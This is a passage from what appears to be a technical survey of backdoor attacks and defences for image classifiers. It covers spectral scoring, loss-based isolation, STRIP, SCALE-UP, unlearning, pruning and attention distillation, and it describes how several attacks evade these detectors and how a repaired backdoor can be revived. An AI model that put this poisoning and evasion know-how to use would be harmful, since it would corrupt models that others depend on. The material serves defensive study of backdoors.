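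### The spectral score

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also take one class at a time, but they score each image instead of forming groups. Let R(x) be the activations of image x in a late layer, and let R̄ be their average over the class. The defender subtracts R̄ from every R(x) and finds the direction v, of length 1, along which these centred activations vary most. This direction is called the top singular vector. The score of an image is

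score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²,

the squared distance from the average along v.

Suppose five images have the label "truck" and the layer has only two activations. Four of the images show trucks and have activations (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, −2). The fifth shows a frog with a white square and has activations (5, 0).

1. The average is (1, 0).
2. The centred activations are (−1, 2), (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, −2) and (4, 0).
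3. The squares of the first coordinates add up to 20 and those of the second to 10. The products of the two coordinates cancel out, so v = (1, 0).
4. Each truck scores 1 and the frog scores 16.

If the frog is instead at (2, 0), closer to the trucks, the average becomes (0.4, 0). After subtracting the average, the squares of the first coordinates add up to only 3.2, while those of the second coordinates still add up to 10, so v is now (0, 1). The trucks score 4, 1, 1 and 4, and the frog scores 0, so the defender would throw away real trucks and keep the poisoned frog.

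Tran and colleagues prove that the method works when the two groups are far enough apart. If ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, it is enough that

(distance between the two averages)² ≥ 6σ² ÷ ε.

The averages must be about 7.7σ apart with 10% poison and about 24.5σ apart with 1%. Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant for the formula, so smaller gaps may be enough in practice. The required gap still grows as the share of poison falls, which makes a few poisoned images harder to find than many.

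Their measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest that a backdoor creates a new direction of this kind. In the cat class, the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, was 1,017 before they added poisoned car images and 1,884 afterwards. The second largest after poisoning was 1,031, close to the old maximum, as if the poison had added one direction and moved the others down one rank.

To clean a dataset, the defender guesses an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, removes 1.5 times that number from each class, starting with the highest-scoring images, and retrains from scratch. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images from one source class to a target class of 5,000 images, using a pixel or a small shape as the trigger. The filter removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 runs in their main results. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but the retrained network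 had an attack success rate (ASR) of only 2.0%. The highest ASR after retraining was 8.3%, and a network trained without poisoned images had an ASR of 8.0% on the same images. Clean accuracy stayed between 92.2% and 93.0%.

The filter removes many clean images because the defender doesn't know which class is the target. If the defender assumes that at most 250 images are poisoned, the filter removes 375 from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, or 3,750 in all.

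Like activation clustering, the spectral score works on each class separately and can handle several targets. But an attacker can make detection harder by using more target classes. If 250 poisoned images are spread over ten classes, each class contains about 0.5% poison instead of 5%, and the squared distance in the formula has to be ten times as large.

### Images that the network learns too fast

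Networks usually learn poisoned images before clean ones. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li and colleagues use this difference to train a clean network on poisoned data. Low loss alone doesn't reliably identify the poisoned images. After 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 10% BadNets poison, only 26% of the lowest-loss images were poisoned, because the network had also learned many clean images by then.

They therefore change the loss during those 20 epochs. If ℓ is the ordinary loss on an image, the network minimizes

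ℓ when ℓ is above 0.5, and −ℓ when ℓ is below 0.5.

A loss of 0.5 means the network gives the image's label a probability of about 61%. Whenever the loss on an image falls below that level, the minus sign makes training raise it again, which keeps the loss on clean images from settling near zero. Li and colleagues argue that the limit doesn't hold for poisoned images because their loss falls so much faster. With the changed loss, all 500 of the lowest-loss images (1% of the dataset) were poisoned.

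That leaves 4,500 poisoned images in the training set. When Li and colleagues discarded the 500 and retrained from scratch, the ASR was still 100%. So they kept the 500 and used them to make the network unlearn the backdoor. After 60 epochs of further training to recover clean accuracy, the last 20 epochs minimize

(average loss on the other images) − (average loss on the 500 isolated images).

The second term rewards the network for failing to predict the attacker's labels. The average attack success rate (ASR) over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.7% to 7.7%. An attack that mixes features of several images was the hardest to remove and kept an ASR of 29.8%. The 500 images were enough to remove the BadNets backdoor even when half of the training set was poisoned.

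Li and colleagues claim that the resulting networks perform as well as networks trained on clean data, but on CIFAR-10 they averaged 84.8% accuracy on clean images, compared with 89.1% for an ordinary network trained on clean data. Much of that gap probably comes from the poison, since the backdoored networks averaged 83.6% without a defence. When the dataset contained no poison, the method reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

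This defence relies on a single target class much more than the two activation methods do. Li and colleagues say the link to a single target is the weakness that makes unlearning possible. A tenth of the poisoned images is enough for unlearning because the network learns the same thing from all of them, unlike in an all-to-all attack. The isolation step will probably also miss the checkerboard images, because their losses weren't unusually low.

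### When activations do not separate

Chen and colleagues expected poisoned and clean images to form separate groups because a poisoned frog still looks mostly like a frog, and a useful network has to tell frogs from trucks. They also doubted that an attacker who could only poison the data would get around the method, since the poisoned images would have to produce truck-like activations in a network whose architecture and training settings the attacker doesn't control. Tran and colleagues likewise called the spectral signature a barrier to designing undetectable attacks.

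An attack published the next year got past the spectral filter. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the paper on Saha and colleagues' clean-label attack, tested the filter on a class with 100 poisoned images and even specified which class to examine. For most pairs of source and target classes, none of the 135 images the filter flagged were poisoned, and in the best case it caught almost half of the poisoned images. Picking 135 images at random would have caught about 15. Poisoned images lying near the middle of the class along v, like the frog at (2, 0), would explain why the filter did worse than chance on most pairs.

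Poisoned and clean images can also be hard to separate in attacks that aren't clean-label. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues used both activation methods to pick out the most suspicious 1% of images under six attacks. Both methods were precise against BadNets and one other attack but did poorly against the other four, including the blended trigger. Li and colleagues suggest that complex triggers covering the whole image produce confusing activations.

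Activation clustering can also make clean data look poisoned. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines patterns that act like triggers in unpoisoned networks. In its tests, activation clustering produced overlapping silhouette scores for image sets with and without these patterns, and many clean sets had some of the highest scores. The tests didn't use poisoned training data, but they show that two well-separated groups can form for reasons other than poisoning.

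Attackers have since designed attacks to avoid this separation. In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) describe AdaptivePatch as suppressing the differences between poisoned and clean features. In their own attack, the attacker uses a separate network to compute a faint trigger that pulls the activations of poisoned images towards the target class's average. They report that the trigger also works on architectures the attacker hasn't seen, with an attack success rate of at least 90% when 0.01% of the data or less is poisoned. On CIFAR-10, 0.01% would be five images. This weakens the argument that an attacker must know the victim's network, though poisoned images that blend in on the attacker's network might still stand out on the victim's.

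Defenders can respond by looking for something other than separate activations. Li and colleagues report that the loss test they designed in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* was the most precise of the three methods against all six attacks. They concede that an attack could keep the loss on poisoned images high, but they knew of no way to do this without control over the training. Defenders can also wait and try to detect the trigger when the attacker uses it. Feng and colleagues list AdaptivePatch among the attacks that don't resist detection at that stage.

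The activation methods are still useful against simpler attacks. In their 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues call them effective against many attacks that use patches or change labels. But a defender who finds no suspicious group can't conclude that a dataset is clean.

### Blending an input with other images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks images as they reach a running network. An all-to-one trigger is meant to work on any image, so it should still work when the defender blends the triggered image with another picture. The defender makes N copies of the incoming image, blends each with a different clean image and runs the network on all of them. If a clean frog image is blended with a ship, a horse and a truck, the predictions should vary, while a frog image with the trigger should be classified as the target class every time.

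STRIP measures this with entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain a set of probabilities is. If the network gives class i the probability qᵢ for one blend, the entropy of that blend is

H = −(sum of qᵢ × log₂ qᵢ over all classes),

and the image's score is the average of H over the N blends. Take ten blends and ten classes. If the network gives the target class a probability of 1 for every blend, the score is 0 bits. If it spreads its prediction evenly, with 0.1 for each class, every blend has an entropy of log₂ 10, and the score is 3.32 bits.

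STRIP's formula measures how unsure the network is about each blend, not how much the labels differ between blends. If ten blends received ten different labels, each with full confidence, the score would still be 0 bits. STRIP works because blending a clean image with others usually lowers the network's confidence as well as changing the label.

The defender sets the threshold using only clean images. On CIFAR-10 with a small trigger, clean images had a mean score of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a defender who accepts wrongly rejecting 1% of clean images sets the threshold at 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or about 0.27 bits, and rejects any image that scores lower.

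Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each trigger, with 100 blends per image.

| Dataset and trigger | Mean score of clean images | Triggered images missed at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small square | 0.196 bits | 1.85% |
| MNIST, heart over the whole image | 0.189 bits | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 bits | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 bits | 0% |
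| German traffic signs, small trigger | 0.53 bits | 0% |

*STRIP: A Defence Against Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* states that a 1% false-alarm rate always kept the miss rate below 1%, but the square trigger on MNIST is an exception. The model's predictions on clean digits had low entropy even when the digits were blended with other images, so clean digits were harder to separate from triggered ones.

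STRIP handled large triggers, which can defeat Neural Cleanse, and completely separated clean images from images with a faint Hello Kitty blended over them. The defender also doesn't need access to the weights. The main drawback is the added time. With ten blends, which were enough for the traffic signs, the check added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 the network took for its ordinary prediction, although running the blends in parallel would shorten this. With the false-alarm rate set to 1%, a system that reads 10,000 clean signs a day would also reject about 100 of them.

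STRIP can handle a network with several target classes as long as each trigger leads to only one class. Gao and colleagues planted ten triggers in a CIFAR-10 network, one for each class. With the false-alarm rate set at 0.5%, STRIP did worst on the trigger for "airplane", missing 0.1% of the images with that trigger.

STRIP has trouble when the backdoor's output depends on the image's original class as well as the trigger. Gao and colleagues trained a network in which the trigger turned seven of the ten classes into "horse" but was meant to leave ships and trucks unaffected. Blending a triggered frog with a truck makes the frog less recognizable, so the backdoor may not activate. The scores of clean and triggered images still had different distributions, but a defender couldn't set a reliable threshold without known triggered images. Gao and colleagues conclude that STRIP is ineffective against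 such attacks. An all-to-all backdoor should cause the same problem.

An attacker who knows about STRIP can also train the network to make uncertain predictions on blended images. Gao and colleagues poisoned 600 images in the usual way, then blended each with ten clean images and gave the blends random labels. The attack success rate was 99.95%, and triggered images had entropy scores about as high as clean ones. But clean images now scored above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32, and their scores no longer followed a normal distribution. A defender who knows what scores to expect would notice this before using the network.

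### Scaling the pixel values

SCALE-UP tests a single image without blending in another. It multiplies all the pixel values by a constant, caps them at the maximum and checks whether the network's label stays the same. Doing this with several constants gives a simple score:

consistency = (number of scaled copies that keep the original label) ÷ (number of scaled copies).

If the classifier labels all five scaled copies of a triggered frog image "truck", the score is 1. A clean frog image that keeps its label in only two of its five copies scores 0.4. The defender treats a high score as a sign of a trigger.

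Multiplying pixel values by 3 turns a grey value of 100 into 255, the maximum, which washes out much of an ordinary photograph. A black and white patch doesn't change, since 0 stays 0 and 255 is already the maximum. A trigger blended faintly into the image can wash out too, because most of its pixels have values in between.

SCALE-UP only checks whether an image keeps its label in the washed-out copies, so it can still work when different triggers lead to different targets. In an all-to-all attack, the network would also have to recognise the object in those copies, and the score should fall if it can't. Like STRIP, SCALE-UP therefore works best when the trigger alone decides the label, although it doesn't add the features of a second class as STRIP does.

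By 2026, many attacks could avoid checks of this kind. Feng and colleagues compare ten attacks and mark five as resistant to input-based detection, a category in which they include STRIP and SCALE-UP. The five include their own attack, the warping attack and Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. They mark others, including BadNets, the blended trigger and an attack with physical triggers, as detectable. The comparison gives only a yes or no for each attack, so it doesn't show how many triggered images a particular detector would miss. Abbasi and colleagues also warn that triggers designed for each image, or trained to survive changes to the image, can get past run-time checks.

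## Removing a backdoor from a trained network

A defender who finds a backdoor can discard the network, but may have no other supplier and too little data to train a new one. Repair methods are meant to stop the network from responding to the trigger while preserving its accuracy on clean images. Some need a trigger and a target class, which the defender gets from a search such as Neural Cleanse. Others need neither and rely on an assumption about where in the network the backdoor sits.

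### Retraining on the recovered trigger

Dirty-label poisoning pairs the trigger with a wrong label. The repair step that Wang and colleagues propose in Neural Cleanse pairs it with the right ones:

1. Take a clean sample of the training data, a tenth of its original size.
2. Add the recovered trigger to 20% of these images.
3. Keep all the true labels, so that a stop sign with the trigger is still labelled "stop sign".
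4. Train the network on the sample for one epoch.

A network that still follows the trigger has a high loss on these images, so training weakens the link to the target class. This is called unlearning. Wang and colleagues applied it to their six backdoored networks and compared it with two alternatives, one using the attacker's true trigger and one using only clean images. (For the PubFig faces they used all the training data, because there was so little.)

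| Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after, recovered trigger | ASR after, true trigger | ASR after, clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.5% | 97.7% | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| German traffic signs | 96.5% | 92.9% | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| YouTube faces | 97.5% | 97.9% | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0% | 95.1% |
| PubFig faces | 95.7% | 97.4% | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% |
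| VGG faces, square | 70.8% | 79.2% | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0% | 10.9% |
| VGG faces, watermark | 71.4% | 78.8% | 97.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The recovered trigger worked almost as well as the true one for removing the backdoor. Clean images alone barely weakened the backdoor in the first four networks but nearly removed it from the two VGG networks. Wang and colleagues think this is because the VGG attack retuned a few specific neurons, while training on poisoned data changes every layer. The VGG networks also became more accurate, but unlearning the trigger doesn't explain that, since clean images alone raised their accuracy just as much.

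Wang and colleagues also tried removing the neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger. In the VGG network with the square, removing 30% of the neurons in one layer cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's square still worked on 87.3% of images. A defender, who can test only with the recovered trigger, would have thought the repair had mostly succeeded.

One round of repair can miss some triggers when several lead to the same target class. When Wang and colleagues trained a traffic-sign network to respond to a white square in any of nine positions, one round of search and unlearning removed only one of the nine triggers. After three rounds, the attack success rate was below 5% for all nine.

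A trigger recovered from a backdoored network may not exactly match the original. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, describes a method that compensates for this by retraining the network on many different patterns that have the same effect as the trigger. For 3 × 3 triggers on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the attack success rate to 9.1% or less. Abbasi and colleagues say that tools for recovering triggers don't work well on triggers that change from image to image.

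### Removing neurons that stay quiet

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, start from the earlier finding that some neurons respond to triggered images but not to clean ones. The defender runs clean images through the network, records each neuron's average activation in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. The defender stops when accuracy on clean images falls below a chosen limit, then fine-tunes the network on clean images.

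The pruning step assumes that the backdoor uses neurons that the network's normal task does not. Liu and colleagues tested pruning on a face-recognition network with the sunglasses trigger. When they allowed accuracy to fall by at most 4 percentage points, pruning alone reduced the attack success rate from about 99% to 0%.

An attacker who controls the training can make a backdoor harder to prune by having the same neurons handle both clean and triggered images. Liu and colleagues did this by training a clean network, removing its inactive neurons and training the rest on poisoned data. They then put the removed neurons back as decoys, with lower biases to keep them inactive. A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys first. In the face-recognition network, pruning had no effect on the backdoor until accuracy on clean images had fallen below 23%.

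Fine-tuning works against this attack because clean images activate the backdoor's neurons, so training on those images changes their weights. It is weaker against an ordinary backdoor, because if a neuron outputs zero for every clean image, its gradient is also zero and fine-tuning doesn't change its weights. Liu and colleagues therefore combine pruning with fine-tuning.

On the face network, fine-tuning alone also reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0%, so that result doesn't show that pruning is needed too. Two other systems provide evidence that it is. Fine-tuning reduced a speech recogniser's ASR from 77% to 43.5%, while fine-pruning reduced it to 2%. On traffic signs, where any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, the ASR was 92.1% after fine-tuning and 28.8% after fine-pruning.

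### Removing neurons that are easy to disturb

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) look for backdoor neurons in every layer, without assuming that they are the least active ones. They multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ lie between −0.4 and 0.4, and search for the values that most increase the loss on clean images. Backdoored networks start to misclassify images under smaller changes than clean networks do, and they assign most of the misclassified images to the target class, even though no image contains the trigger. This is probably because larger weights and biases can activate a backdoor neuron that is normally inactive.

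To decide which neurons to remove, Wu and Wang give each neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights, and minimize

α × (loss with the masks) + (1 − α) × (highest loss with the masks and a disturbance),

with α = 0.2. The first part preserves clean accuracy, and the second favours networks that a disturbance can't easily upset. They then remove every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and do no fine-tuning. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so a small number of images is enough to set the masks.

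Against a blended noise trigger on CIFAR-10, this method removed 233 neurons, which cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 0.46% and clean accuracy from 94.8% to 93.4%. A more thorough search for the worst disturbance left a higher ASR of 31.3%, because it made too many ordinary neurons look suspicious.

Pruning assumes that the network can do without the neurons the backdoor depends on. This held for the convolutional layers of a small digit-recognition network, where removing two neurons cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99.0%. In the same network's fully connected layer, Wu and Wang removed 150 neurons, but the ASR was still 4.42% and clean accuracy fell to 92.5%.

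### Copying attention from a fine-tuned network

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, keep all the neurons. They fine-tune a copy of the backdoored network on clean images and use it as a "teacher" for the original network, the "student". At several layers they compute an attention map, which adds up the squared activations at each position in the image:

A = sum of Fᵢ² over all channels i,

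where a channel is the output of one filter. In a backdoored network, the map for a triggered image is concentrated on the trigger. The student trains on clean images to minimize

(classification loss) + β × (sum over layers of the distance between the teacher's and the student's maps),

with each map scaled to length 1.

The method assumes that fine-tuning has already weakened the backdoor in the teacher, and that the backdoor affects where activity is concentrated. It doesn't require separate backdoor neurons. Li and colleagues argue that because the map combines all the channels, backdoor neurons receive a gradient even when clean images don't activate them. This can't be true of a neuron that outputs exactly zero, because the gradient of its square is also zero, but it could be true of weakly active neurons.

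The tests covered six attacks and used 5% of the clean training data. The backdoored networks had an average attack success rate of 99.0% and a clean accuracy of 83.5%.

| Repair | Average ASR | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 37.4% | 80.6% |
| Fine-pruning | 67.0% | 80.5% |
| Attention distillation | 7.2% | 80.8% |

Li and colleagues chose a different β for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. They suggest raising β until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level. Xia, Wang and colleagues, who propose a competing method in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (2022), report that attention distillation still leaves a noticeable attack success rate.

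Fine-pruning did especially badly on BadNets in this comparison, with 99.7% of triggered images still reaching the target class. When Wu and Wang tested it on BadNets with a different network and 500 clean images, the figure was only 5.3%. Li and colleagues suspect that their own network had so few neurons in its last convolutional layer that clean and backdoor behaviour shared them. Fine-pruning assumes that the two use separate neurons, which may be true in a wide network but not in a narrow one, even for the same type of attack.

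### Clean accuracy and the amount of clean data

Any change strong enough to remove a backdoor may also make the network less accurate on ordinary images. Wu and Wang found this when they fine-tuned backdoored networks on 500 clean images. Doubling the step size reduced the average attack success rate over six attacks from 12.4% to 3.0%, but it also reduced average accuracy on clean images from 90.5% to 87.0%.

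They repeated their comparison with 5,000, 500 and 50 clean CIFAR-10 images. The six attacks included a patch, a blended pattern, input-specific triggers and two clean-label attacks, and one was all-to-all. Before repair, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 97.6% and clean accuracy averaged 94.0%. Each cell below gives the average ASR, then the average clean accuracy. Fine-tuning uses the smaller step size.

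| Clean images | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.1%, 87.1% | 2.2%, 86.7% | 1.9%, 93.5% |
| 500 | 12.4%, 90.5% | 21.3%, 92.0% | 1.2%, 92.5% |
| 50 | 43.6%, 88.9% | 34.2%, 90.4% | 2.1%, 87.5% |

With 5,000 images, all three methods removed most of the backdoor and differed mainly in accuracy. With 50 images, fine-tuning and fine-pruning failed completely against some attacks. For example, the blended trigger's ASR stayed at about 100% after either method. Adversarial neuron pruning still reduced the ASR, but it also lowered accuracy by more than 6 percentage points.

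*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) gives the usual explanation for such losses, which is that the network may overfit to a small clean set that doesn't represent all the training data. But fine-tuning and fine-pruning both gave lower accuracy with 5,000 images than with 500. Wu and Wang suggest that a network can fit 500 images with little change to its weights, which would preserve its old accuracy but also more of the backdoor.

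Attention distillation needs more data than adversarial neuron pruning. In Li and colleagues' experiments, attention distillation reduced the average attack success rate to 35.9% with 1% of the training data, and to almost zero with 20%.

### Bringing the backdoor back

All of these experiments measure a repair's success by the ASR of the original trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether repair had removed the backdoor itself. They repaired networks from BackdoorBench, then retrained them for five epochs on 1,000 images, almost all of them clean. The set contained five poisoned images for BadNets, one for a blended noise trigger, ten for SSBA and two for Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. They used so few because ten BadNets images would have put the backdoor into a clean network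 too.

The table gives the ASR before and after this retraining for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 5%. I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST are modified forms of fine-tuning, and BTI-DBF retrains on a recovered trigger. For the "true trigger" row, Min and colleagues fine-tuned on correctly labelled images containing the attacker's own trigger.

| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Clean-label |
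|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
| True trigger | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 1.6% → 100% | 5.8% → 100% | 1.6% → 94.0% | 2.5% → 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 2.1% → 100% | 2.0% → 78.9% | 4.8% → 72.2% | 3.1% → 97.9% |
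| FST | 0.8% → 100% | 0.8% → 99.9% | 0.6% → 85.5% | 0.4% → 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1% → 100% | 0.0% → 99.8% | 2.5% → 68.6% | 2.6% → 100% |

All five practical methods succeeded against all four attacks by the ordinary measures, reducing the ASR to below 6% and clean accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points. But none of them kept the ASR low after the retraining. The never-backdoored network learned very little from the same few images, so the repaired networks must have kept some of the backdoor. The network repaired with the true trigger was about as resistant to retraining as the never-backdoored one, which shows that thorough removal is possible, at least for a defender who knows the trigger.

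The results varied more on a larger network, ResNet-50. After repair with I-BAU, retraining brought the BadNets backdoor back to only 17.9%, but the blended one returned to 98.5%. Poisoning fewer images can also make a backdoor harder to repair. Min and colleagues left the clean-label attack out of their tests at a poisoning rate of 1% because most methods couldn't remove it even before the retraining.

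*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a model that writes text about images. After fine-pruning, 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore a high attack success rate.

An attacker could exploit this if the owner of a repaired network later trains it on new data containing a few poisoned images. Min and colleagues also revived backdoors without changing the repaired network. They trained a generator to add a faint change, at most 16 levels out of 255, to each triggered image so that the repaired network would respond as its retrained copy did. This raised the ASR by 66 percentage points on average. The same generator had little effect on clean images or on networks that never had a backdoor, so the changes weren't ordinary adversarial perturbations.

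Making the retrained copy requires the repaired network's weights, although Min and colleagues describe the attack as needing only to query the network. An attacker without the weights could build the generator on a different repaired network. When Min and colleagues tested generators on networks repaired by other methods, the average attack success rate was 32.1%.

### Moving further from the backdoored weights

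To find out why the backdoor returns so easily, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each backdoored network, W₀, with those of its repaired version, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t) × W₀ + t × W₁.

At t = 1 the network is the repaired one, and as t falls it moves back towards the backdoored one. For the practical methods, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% once t was below 0.5. For the network repaired with the true trigger, it stayed low until t was below 0.2. The practical methods seem to stop as soon as the ASR is low, when a little training can still restore the backdoor.

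The paper's own method, path-aware minimization, is designed to move the weights further away. At each step it shifts the current weights W slightly towards W₀, computes the gradient there on clean images and on correctly labelled images with a recovered trigger, and applies that gradient to W. The network therefore keeps learning to ignore the trigger even after the ASR at W is low. On the ResNet-18 from the table, the ASR after retraining was 3.9% for BadNets, 2.7% for the blended trigger, 3.3% for SSBA and 8.3% for the clean-label attack. Average clean accuracy was 92.7% after the repair, compared with 94.6% for the backdoored networks.

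Min and colleagues report an average attack success rate (ASR) below 4.5% after retraining on all three of their datasets, but their figures for TinyImageNet average 7.5%, and the ASR for SSBA is 14.3%. On CIFAR-10, they also used a larger shift towards W₀ for some attacks than for others. A defender who doesn't know the attack would have to choose the shift by watching clean accuracy, as Min and colleagues recommend.

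## Attacks that use more than one target class

Neural Cleanse can supply a trigger for repair only if the target class stands out from the others. The target class usually does stand out in an all-to-one attack, which is the attack most researchers had in mind when they designed their defences.

"Single target" can refer to two different attacks. Gu and colleagues used "single target attack" for what is now called one-to-one. In Neural Cleanse, Wang, Yao and colleagues define a backdoor as one that "misclassifies arbitrary inputs into the same specific target label", which is all-to-one. They also assume that most classes aren't targets, because an attacker who plants many backdoors in one network risks discovery.

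With ten classes, there are 10 all-to-one maps and ten billion possible label maps in total. The number of all-to-X maps falls between these. For exactly two target classes, there are 45 ways to choose the targets and 2¹⁰ − 2 = 1,022 ways to divide the ten classes between them, which makes 45,990 maps. For exactly five targets, there are about 1.3 billion.

But each of these maps consists of source-target pairs, and only 90 pairs are possible, so a defender who can test pairs reliably doesn't have to guess the whole map.

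### Triggers that work on one source class

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) began *Demon in the Variant* with an ordinary backdoor attack on a classifier of German traffic signs. They added a trigger to 200 images from a single class and labelled them as the target class. The trained network put 99.6% of triggered images from that single class in the target class, but also 54.6% of triggered images from all classes together. It even put 98.7% of random images that belonged to no class in the target class when they carried the trigger.

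The attack spread because the trigger alone predicted the label of every poisoned image, so the network could fit those labels without using the source class. With 2,000 poisoned images from the same class, the share of all triggered images classified as the target rose only to 67.1%, compared with 95.8% when the 2,000 images came from ten classes.

Tang and colleagues added "cover images" to the training data to restrict the trigger to one source class. These images come from other classes and carry the trigger, but keep their correct labels. Since the trigger no longer always appears with the target label, the network has to combine the trigger with the image's content. When 2% of the training images were mislabelled and another 0.1% were cover images, the attack succeeded on 97.0% of triggered images from the source class and 12.1% of those from other classes. With 1% cover images, the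 figures were 98.0% and 4.7%.

They then ran Neural Cleanse, which looks for one pattern that works on images from every class, on 1,376 networks with source-specific backdoors. It flagged the real target in only 89 of them (6.5%). It also wrongly flagged 3,096 other classes, or 5.4% of all non-target classes, so the real target was hardly more likely to be flagged than any other class.

STRIP did badly too, although Tang and colleagues gave it an unrealistic advantage by blending each input only with images from the source class, when a defender wouldn't know which class that was. To catch 95% of triggered traffic signs, it had to reject 54.2% of clean ones. Activation clustering failed because the activations of triggered images now mixed with those of real target-class images.

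Their own defence, SCAn, examines the training data one class at a time but uses information from all the classes. It treats the activations r of an image as a sum,

r = μ + ε,

where μ is the same for every image of a class and ε is variation such as pose or lighting. Tang and colleagues assume that ε follows the same distribution in every class and estimate it from a small clean dataset. SCAn then tests whether the images under each label fit one value of μ or need two. A label that needs two probably contains poisoned images from another class. The assumption is plausible for faces and traffic signs, but less so for a dataset that mixes frogs with trucks.

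### Testing pairs of classes

A defender who has only the finished network can search for a backdoor one pair of classes at a time, as the Neural Cleanse paper suggests. The method in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) looks for the smallest change that makes the network assign a fixed share of one class's images, such as 80%, to another class.

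When there are many searches to run, the K-Arm detector saves time by concentrating on the most promising candidates instead of finishing every search. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), it reduces scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another detector that searches every class.

False alarms are a harder problem, because two classes may look alike. *EX-RAY* (2021) gives an example of a detector finding a small pattern that turns one class into another, but only because the pattern resembles the symbol in the middle of the target class's images. False alarms are less of a problem in an all-to-one search, where the pattern has to work on images of every class.

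*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) distinguishes a backdoor from a natural similarity between two classes by searching in both directions. If two classes are similar, a small pattern should turn either one into the other, whereas a one-to-one backdoor makes only one direction easy. The test could fail if the attacker's label map swaps two classes, since both directions would then be easy.

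*UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) instead tests whether a trigger found for one pair of classes also works on other pairs. Suppose an all-to-all attack makes the network label triggered 0s as 1 and triggered 4s as 5. The defender searches for a pattern that makes the network label 0s as 1, adds it to images of 4s and counts how many the network labels as 5. The count will be high if the pattern is close to the attacker's trigger. There is no reason to expect a high count if the pattern only exploits the resemblance between 0s and 1s.

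UMD selects a group of class pairs whose patterns work on each other's images, then checks whether those patterns are unusually small. For ten classes, this takes 90 searches and 90 × 89 = 8,010 transfer tests. Each transfer test only requires running the network on some images. The defender doesn't need to know the number of targets or the label map. Xiang and colleagues report that UMD's detection accuracy against a range of label maps was 17% higher than the best earlier detectors' on CIFAR-10, 4% higher on traffic signs and 8% higher on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

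### A separate trigger for each target

An attacker can also plant several triggers that each send images to a different class. *NNoculation* (2020) calls this a multi-trigger multi-target attack. The network then contains several all-to-one backdoors, so a defender can still search for each trigger by testing one class at a time.

The comparison between classes fails when too many of them are targets. Wang, Yao and colleagues planted triggers with different colours in their networks and increased the number of target classes until Neural Cleanse could no longer detect the backdoors reliably. The limit was 3 of 10 classes for the digits, 8 of 43 for the traffic signs, 24 of 65 for the PubFig faces and 375 of 1,283 for the YouTube faces.

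Beyond those limits, the search still recovered the right triggers. In the traffic-sign networks, the target classes had smaller masks than the other classes, but there were too many target classes for the outlier test to work. A defender can therefore skip the test and make the network unlearn the recovered pattern for every class. When all 43 traffic-sign classes were targets, this reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) to 2.83%.

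### Choosing the target at test time

With a trigger for every class, the attacker can pick any target when the attack takes place. Doan and colleagues call their version of this attack Marksman. Its trigger function takes the wanted class c as well as the image x, and the backdoored network should satisfy

f(T(c, x)) = c for every class c.

There is no label map G(y), because the attacker's choice replaces it. The same frog can become a truck today and a ship tomorrow.

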